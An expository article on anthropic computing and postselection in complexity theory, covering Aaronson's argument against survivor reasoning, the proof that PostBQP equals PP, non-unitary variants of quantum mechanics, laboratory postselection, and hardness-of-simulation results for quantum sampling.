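In *Computational Complexity and the Anthropic Principle*, a talk to physicists at Stanford, Aaronson (2006) used the algorithm to argue that people are not always entitled to take their own existence for granted when they calculate probabilities. If they were, they could solve NP-complete problems efficiently, which the NP Hardness Assumption rules out.

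The conclusion rules out only unrestricted use of anthropic reasoning. Aaronson does not object to explaining the Earth's distance from the Sun by the fact that observers need a planet at a tolerable temperature. Physicists at the time were arguing about whether anthropic reasoning belonged in science, and he wanted to ask instead when it is valid.

### Copies, and Adam and Eve

The 2006 talk also describes a version in which nobody dies. The user guesses a solution to a puzzle with n variables and does nothing if it is wrong. If it is right, the user makes 2^(2n) exact copies of themselves. This works if people are more likely to find themselves in a branch with more copies of them. With 10 variables and one solution, the branch with the right guess has a weight of 1/1,024 but holds 1,048,576 copies, so under that assumption the user should be 99.9% confident of being there. The calculation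 is the same as the one for BPP_path, with copies in place of extra coin tosses.

Making so many copies needn't take exponential time. Each copy makes two more, which travel billions of light years apart before doing the same, and the expansion of the universe keeps providing room. For n variables, this takes only 2n rounds. Ten variables have only 1,024 possible settings, but the method would still take 20 rounds, each with a journey of billions of years.

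Aaronson's lecture ends with a related puzzle about Adam and Eve, the first two people. They pick a random setting for a formula with n variables and resolve to have no children if it is a solution, and 2^(2n) descendants if it isn't. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption tells people to reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who ever lives in their world. With 10 variables again, only 2 people in 1,048,578 are Adam or Eve if the setting is wrong, but everyone is if it is right. Since they know they are the first two, they should be about 99.8% confident that their guess is right, even though it had only a 1 in 1,024 chance.

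Adding Bostrom's Self-Indication Assumption, which says that a person is more likely to exist in a world with more people, avoids this result. It raises the probability of the crowded world by exactly as much as it had fallen, so the chance of a right guess returns to 1 in 1,024. But the copying algorithm relies on the same kind of assumption, so someone who accepts the NP Hardness Assumption has a reason to distrust both of Bostrom's rules, at least in their unrestricted form.

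These variants test anthropic reasoning better than the deadly one because people who guess wrong survive to find out. In branches with 1,023/1,024 of the total weight, Adam and Eve check their setting and find that it fails, despite having been 99.8% confident that it would work.

### Does the argument work?

Aaronson states the NP Hardness Assumption in concrete terms so that nobody can dismiss it as a claim about infinitely large problems. The problem is to decide whether a network of 10^8 points contains 10^7 points that are all directly linked to one another. The assumption is that no physical procedure lets you do this in general, with a probability of at least 2/3, within 10^80 seconds "as experienced by you". The new algorithms for SAT don't threaten this assumption because the network is far too small for them to help.

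The last phrase is the weak point, because in most branches of anthropic computing "you" experience nothing at the end. Aaronson comes close to this problem when he remarks that it helps if someone exists later who counts as the person who chose the question.

If the 2/3 refers to all branches, by weight, anthropic computing fails the test badly. For a 100-variable formula with one solution, the user gets an answer with a probability of about 10^−30. The assumption is then safe, but it no longer counts against survivor reasoning, because a defender can accept that figure and still expect to see a solution.

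If the 2/3 instead refers only to branches where the user is alive to experience an answer, anthropic computing passes the test, and the assumption does conflict with survivor reasoning. But a defender can reject the assumption on this reading, because the evidence for it comes from soap bubbles, rockets and quantum computers, whose users survive whether or not they get an answer. The argument persuades only people who already trust the assumption more than survivor reasoning.

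Aaronson divides his assumption into a mathematical part, which includes P ≠ NP, and a physical part. The physical part is that nothing in nature gives an exponential speedup to a search that can only propose answers and test them. Anthropic computing is a search of this kind, so it conflicts with the physical part. A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't settle the matter, since a defender of survivor reasoning can accept it too. A proof that P = NP would refute the assumption as a whole but leave the conflict with the physical part in place.

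## PostBQP: the same idea as exact mathematics

An ordinary randomized computer with postselection can solve the problems in PostBPP. In 2004 Aaronson showed that a quantum computer with postselection can solve exactly the problems in PP, a class that John Gill had defined in 1972 without any quantum mechanics.

### BQP, PostBQP and PP

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, each with one amplitude for 0 and another for 1. BQP, the quantum counterpart of BPP, is the class of yes/no problems a quantum computer can solve quickly, again with at least a 2/3 chance of the right answer.

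PostBQP is BQP with postselection, as Aaronson defined it in *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time*. The computer runs a quantum circuit, and the user then measures two qubits. The first determines whether the run counts, and the second gives the answer. Three conditions must hold:

1. The first qubit has some chance of being 1, however small.
2. If the right answer is yes, then among the runs in which the first qubit is 1, the second is 1 with probability at least 2/3.
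3. If the right answer is no, then among those same runs, the second qubit is 1 with probability at most 1/3.

In quantum bogosort, the first qubit would be 1 if the list were sorted. Condition 1 excludes circuits that discard every run, as the joke algorithm does when a formula has no solution.

PP stands for "probabilistic polynomial time". One of its hardest problems is to decide whether at least half of all settings of a formula's variables make it true. This is difficult when the number that do is close to half. With 100 variables, half of the settings is 2^99, and an ordinary computer that sampled settings at random would need about 4 × 10^59 samples to begin to tell 2^99 from 2^99 − 1. Checking every setting would be faster, at about 1.3 × 10^30 checks.

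Aaronson's theorem is that PostBQP and PP are the same class. The proof has to show that each contains the other.

### Adding up the paths

The easier half is proving that PP contains PostBQP. The proof uses the Hadamard gate, a basic quantum operation that turns 0 into an equal combination of 0 and 1, each with amplitude 1/√2. It turns 1 into the same combination, except that the amplitude for 1 is −1/√2.

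Suppose a qubit starts at 0 and goes through two Hadamard gates. It can end at 1 by two paths, 0→0→1 and 0→1→1. The first path contributes an amplitude of 1/2 and the second −1/2, so they cancel and the qubit never ends at 1. The two paths that end at 0 contribute 1/2 each, which add to 1, so the qubit always ends at 0.

The same method works for any quantum circuit. There may be exponentially many paths, but each one's contribution is easy to calculate. The probability of a result is the square of a sum over paths, and multiplying out the square gives a sum over pairs of paths, with some terms positive and some negative.

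Solving a PostBQP problem means comparing the probability that a run is kept and answers yes with the probability that it is kept and answers no. One is always at least twice the other, so it doesn't matter how rare the kept runs are. A randomized program can pick a pair of paths at random and vote "yes" if the pair adds to the first probability or subtracts from the second, and "no" if it does the reverse. If the pair affects neither, it votes by tossing a fair coin. Most of the possible votes are "yes" exactly when the right answer is yes, and deciding whether most votes are "yes" is a PP problem.

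### Detecting a bare majority

The other half of the proof is a quantum algorithm that uses postselection to decide whether at least half of the settings work. Let n be the number of variables and s the number of settings that make the formula true. (A small adjustment to the formula ensures that s is never 0.)

1. The computer prepares an equal combination of all 2^n settings, with an extra qubit that is 1 for the settings that work. It applies a Hadamard gate to each of the n qubits that hold the setting and keeps the run only if they all then read 0. This leaves the extra qubit with amplitudes in the proportion 2^n − s for 0 and s for 1.
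2. Applying a Hadamard gate to the extra qubit would change the proportion to 2^n for 0 and 2^n − 2s for 1. The second number is the failures minus the successes, so it is positive only if fewer than half of the settings work.
3. The computer adds a control qubit, with amplitudes for 0 and 1 in the ratio 1 to 2^i. It applies the Hadamard gate from step 2 only where the control is 1, and keeps the run only if the extra qubit reads 1. The control's amplitudes are then in the proportion s for 0 and 2^i × (2^n − 2s)/√2 for 1.
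4. The computer tests whether the control is close to |+⟩, the state with equal amplitudes for 0 and 1. It repeats everything for each whole number i from −n to n.

The overlap with |+⟩ measures closeness, and its square is the probability of passing the test. For three variables, there are eight settings and seven values of i:

| i | Overlap if 3 settings work | If 4 work | If 5 work |
|---|---|---|---|
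| −3 | 0.747 | 0.707 | 0.682 |
| −2 | 0.785 | 0.707 | 0.655 |
| −1 | 0.850 | 0.707 | 0.601 |
| 0 | 0.941 | 0.707 | 0.488 |
| 1 | 0.9996 | 0.707 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 0.956 | 0.707 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.865 | 0.707 | 0.361 |

If three settings work, the control's amplitudes at i = 1 are nearly equal, in the ratio 3 to 2.83, so it passes the test 99.9% of the time. If four work, 2^n − 2s is zero, so the control is 0 for every i and passes half the time. If five work, the second amplitude is negative, so the control passes less than half the time.

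This works for any n. If fewer than half of the settings work, both amplitudes are positive, and raising i by one doubles the second relative to the first. At some i, the two amplitudes are therefore within a factor of √2 of each other, which gives an overlap of at least 0.985 and a pass rate of at least 97%. If at least half of the settings work, the pass rate never exceeds 50%. Aaronson's algorithm makes n attempts at each value of i, or 20,100 attempts for 100 variables, to tell the two cases apart with very little chance of error.

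Those attempts count only the runs that postselection keeps. In the three-variable example with s = 3 and i = 1, the computer keeps 53% of runs in step 1 and 10% of those in step 3, or about one in 19 overall. With 100 variables and s one short of half, it keeps about one run in 3 × 10^59 at the value of i that matters. If the computer had to repeat runs until it got one to keep, instead of postselecting, the algorithm would be about as slow as polling settings at random.

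### Why quantum postselection seems stronger

Classical postselection can make a rare path dominate, but probabilities add and cannot cancel. In the quantum algorithm, successes and failures cancel, leaving only their difference, which postselection then magnifies, however small it is.

There is good evidence, but no proof, that quantum postselection is stronger than classical postselection. PostBPP, the classical version, lies inside the polynomial hierarchy. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that an ordinary computer with instant answers to PP questions could solve every problem in that hierarchy. If PostBPP were equal to PP, the hierarchy would collapse to its third level, which most complexity theorists think is very unlikely.

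### A short answer to an old question

When Gill defined PP, he asked whether it is closed under intersection. Closure would mean that whenever two yes/no questions are in PP, the question "are both answers yes?" is in PP too.

The obvious method, running both programs and accepting if both accept, fails because it can accept more often when one answer is no than when both are yes. If each program accepts 51% of the time, both answers are yes, but both programs accept only 26% of the time. If one always accepts and the other accepts 49% of the time, the second answer is no, yet both accept 49% of the time.

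The question stayed open for 18 years, until Richard Beigel, Nick Reingold and Daniel Spielman used ratios of polynomials to show that PP is closed under intersection. With PostBQP the proof is almost immediate. Repeating each program reduces its chance of error to 1/6. The computer then keeps only the runs in which both postselections succeed, and answers yes if both programs do. The chance that either is wrong is at most 1/3, as the definition requires. Aaronson noticed this about a year after proving his theorem, whose proof takes about a page.

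Lance Fortnow, Stephen Fenner and Stuart Kurtz had tried a similar approach in 1990. They wanted to define a class that looked weaker than PP, show that it was closed under intersection, and prove that it equalled PP. Aaronson remarks that their plan lacked only quantum mechanics.

The short proof works only if both questions are fixed in advance. If the second question depends on the answer to the first, postselection can magnify a tiny chance that the first answer was wrong, just as it magnifies the small chance that a universe destroyer fails.

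A quantum computer appears to become somewhat more powerful if it can choose what to postselect on based on earlier measurements. *Rewindable Quantum Computation and Its Equivalence to Cloning and Adaptive Postselection* (2022) showed that this ability is equivalent to copying unknown quantum states, or to undoing measurements, neither of which quantum theory allows. In *Modifications of Quantum Computation and Adaptive Queries to PP*, Miloschewsky and Podder (2025) showed that such a computer is exactly as powerful as an ordinary randomized computer that can ask PP questions one after another and get instant answers.

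### Changing the laws of quantum mechanics

Quantum gates are unitary, meaning they can be reversed and never change the total weight. Aaronson asked what a computer could do with non-unitary gates if the amplitudes were then rescaled so that the weights added up to 1 again.

Such a gate would make quantum bogosort work without killing anyone. Suppose the computer shuffles 10 items, sets a qubit to 1 if they are in order, and applies a gate that divides the amplitude for 0 by 2^20. This divides the weight of the unsorted branches by 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. Before the gate, the unsorted branches outweighed the sorted ones by 3,628,799 to 1. After the gate and rescaling, the list is in order with probability about 99.9997%. Aaronson proved that a quantum computer with gates like this could quickly solve exactly the problems in PP.

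Changing the rule that probability is the square of the amplitude would have a similar effect. A Hadamard gate on a fresh qubit splits an outcome with amplitude a into two, each with amplitude a/√2. Their squares add up to a², so the total probability stays the same. If probability were the fourth power of the amplitude, the total would fall from a⁴ to a⁴/2. A computer could then make failed runs much less likely by applying Hadamard gates to extra qubits only in those runs. Aaronson showed that any power other than 2 would allow a quantum computer to solve at least every problem in PP.

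He suggests that this may help explain why quantum mechanics is unitary and why probabilities are the squares of amplitudes. Here, as in his argument against survivor reasoning, he assumes that nature doesn't permit such powerful computation.

In *Computational Complexity and Simulability of Non-Hermitian Quantum Dynamics* (2025), Barch and Lidar applied the same reasoning to laboratory systems that seem to follow non-unitary laws, such as optical devices that lose light. They proved that adding any single fixed non-unitary gate to a quantum computer, with rescaling, gives it exactly the power of PP. They concluded that a real device of this kind must have a hidden drawback, most likely an exponentially small chance of success.

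### Deleting branches or only the people in them

Step 2 of the joke could mean two things. The first is that destroying a universe deletes its branch and rescales the rest. That operation is non-unitary, so quantum mechanics as physicists know it would have to be wrong. The user could then expect a sorted list from the physics alone, without any theory about survival.

The user could also send messages faster than light, as Aaronson's *Is Quantum Mechanics An Island In Theoryspace?* (2004) implies. Suppose Alice and Bob each have one of two entangled qubits, which are equally likely to be both 0 or both 1. If Alice deletes the branches in which her qubit is 0, Bob's is certain to be 1, however far away he is. To send him a 0 instead, she deletes the branches in which hers is 1.

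If destroying a universe only kills everyone in it, the laws of physics are unchanged, and the user must also assume that branches without survivors don't count. Aaronson's theorem shows how much a computer could do if that assumption were true, but gives no reason to believe it.

### Postselection in the laboratory

Experimenters routinely use postselection, but they have to repeat the runs that fail. *Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor* (Rosenfeld, Gidney and colleagues, 2025) describes its use at Google to prepare "magic states", qubit states that an error-corrected quantum computer uses up to perform certain gates. If any check detects an error, the attempt stops and starts again. This reduced the error about 40-fold, to roughly 1 in 10,000, but only 8% of attempts passed every check, so each success took about 12 attempts on average.

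*Reducing Postselection Overhead in Magic-State Cultivation by In-Patch Multiplexing* (2026) describes a case where the checks reject 97.2% of attempts, so each success takes about 36 attempts. Trying at four sites at once reduces this to 9.7 rounds. That is still about 39 attempts, so the method saves time without making each attempt more likely to succeed.

Repeating an experiment until many random results come out a particular way becomes impractical. Each additional two-way measurement can double the number of runs needed, so matching a given record of 20 such measurements, with both outcomes equally likely each time, takes about a million. *Postselection-free experimental observation of the measurement-induced phase transition* (2025) avoided this by using an ordinary computer to interpret whatever results came up. A laboratory version of quantum bogosort would have to keep reshuffling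 until the list came out sorted, as ordinary bogosort does.

Noise is a further problem because postselection can favour runs that contain errors. *Computational complexity of injective projected entangled pair states* (2025) shows that if the noise is below a certain threshold, a postselected quantum computation can in principle be made reliable, even when the postselection itself is faulty.

### Proving that quantum devices are hard to imitate

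PostBQP is mainly used today to argue that ordinary computers can't imitate certain quantum devices. Bremner, Jozsa and Shepherd (2010), in *Classical simulation of commuting quantum computations implies collapse of the polynomial hierarchy*, studied circuits whose gates can go in any order without affecting the result. These circuits seem unable to do much ordinary arithmetic, but with postselection they can solve every problem in PP. An extra qubit and a measurement can replace each gate they lack, but only if the measurement gives the right result, which happens half the time. Postselection keeps only the runs in which all these measurements give the right result.

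Suppose a program on an ordinary computer could quickly produce random outputs with the same probabilities as any of these circuits. Adding postselection would then give ordinary computers the power of PP too, so PostBPP would equal PP and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Such a program therefore probably doesn't exist. The argument holds even if the program gets each probability wrong by up to 41%. Nobody has to carry out any postselection, because the argument uses it only to compare the circuits with ordinary computers.

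In *The Computational Complexity of Linear Optics* (2010), Aaronson and Arkhipov reached a similar conclusion about "boson sampling", in which identical photons pass through a network of beam splitters and detectors count where they come out. They also explained that the argument's main weakness is that it requires the imitation to get every probability nearly right in proportion, including exponentially small ones. A real optical device, which loses photons, can't do that either. To cover imitations that are only roughly right overall, they needed two unproven conjectures about the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant of a matrix.

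Āboliņš and Ambainis (2026) extended the argument to simpler devices and larger errors in *A sharp interaction-degree threshold for simulating QAOA*. They showed that the output of QAOA, a quantum method for optimization problems, is hard for an ordinary computer to imitate even if each variable interacts with only three others and the imitation's probabilities are wrong by a factor that grows almost exponentially with the number of qubits. In the proof, they first repeat the postselected computation until the odds in favour of the right answer are too large for such errors to reverse. If each variable interacts with at most two others, an ordinary computer can imitate short versions of QAOA exactly. The optimization problem can be trivial to solve even when the output is hard to imitate, so being hard to imitate doesn't make a device useful.

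Burkat, Strelchuk and Studziński (2026), in *The Power of Power-of-SWAP*, began with the same argument for circuits that use only one kind of interaction between qubits. They then found they didn't need postselection, because these circuits can already solve everything in BQP.

Experiments have tested a related task, sampling the output of randomly chosen quantum circuits. In *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, Hangleiter (2026) argues that quantum computers have beaten ordinary ones at this task, although fewer than half of the researchers he informally polled seemed to agree. The machines are so noisy that many of their scores are below 1%, where 100% is perfect sampling and 0 is random guessing. The exact argument from PostBQP doesn't cover samples that poor, so the claim also depends on evidence that noisy sampling is hard to imitate. As far as Hangleiter knows, ordinary computers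 have matched only the first of these experiments, which Google ran in 2019 with 53 qubits.
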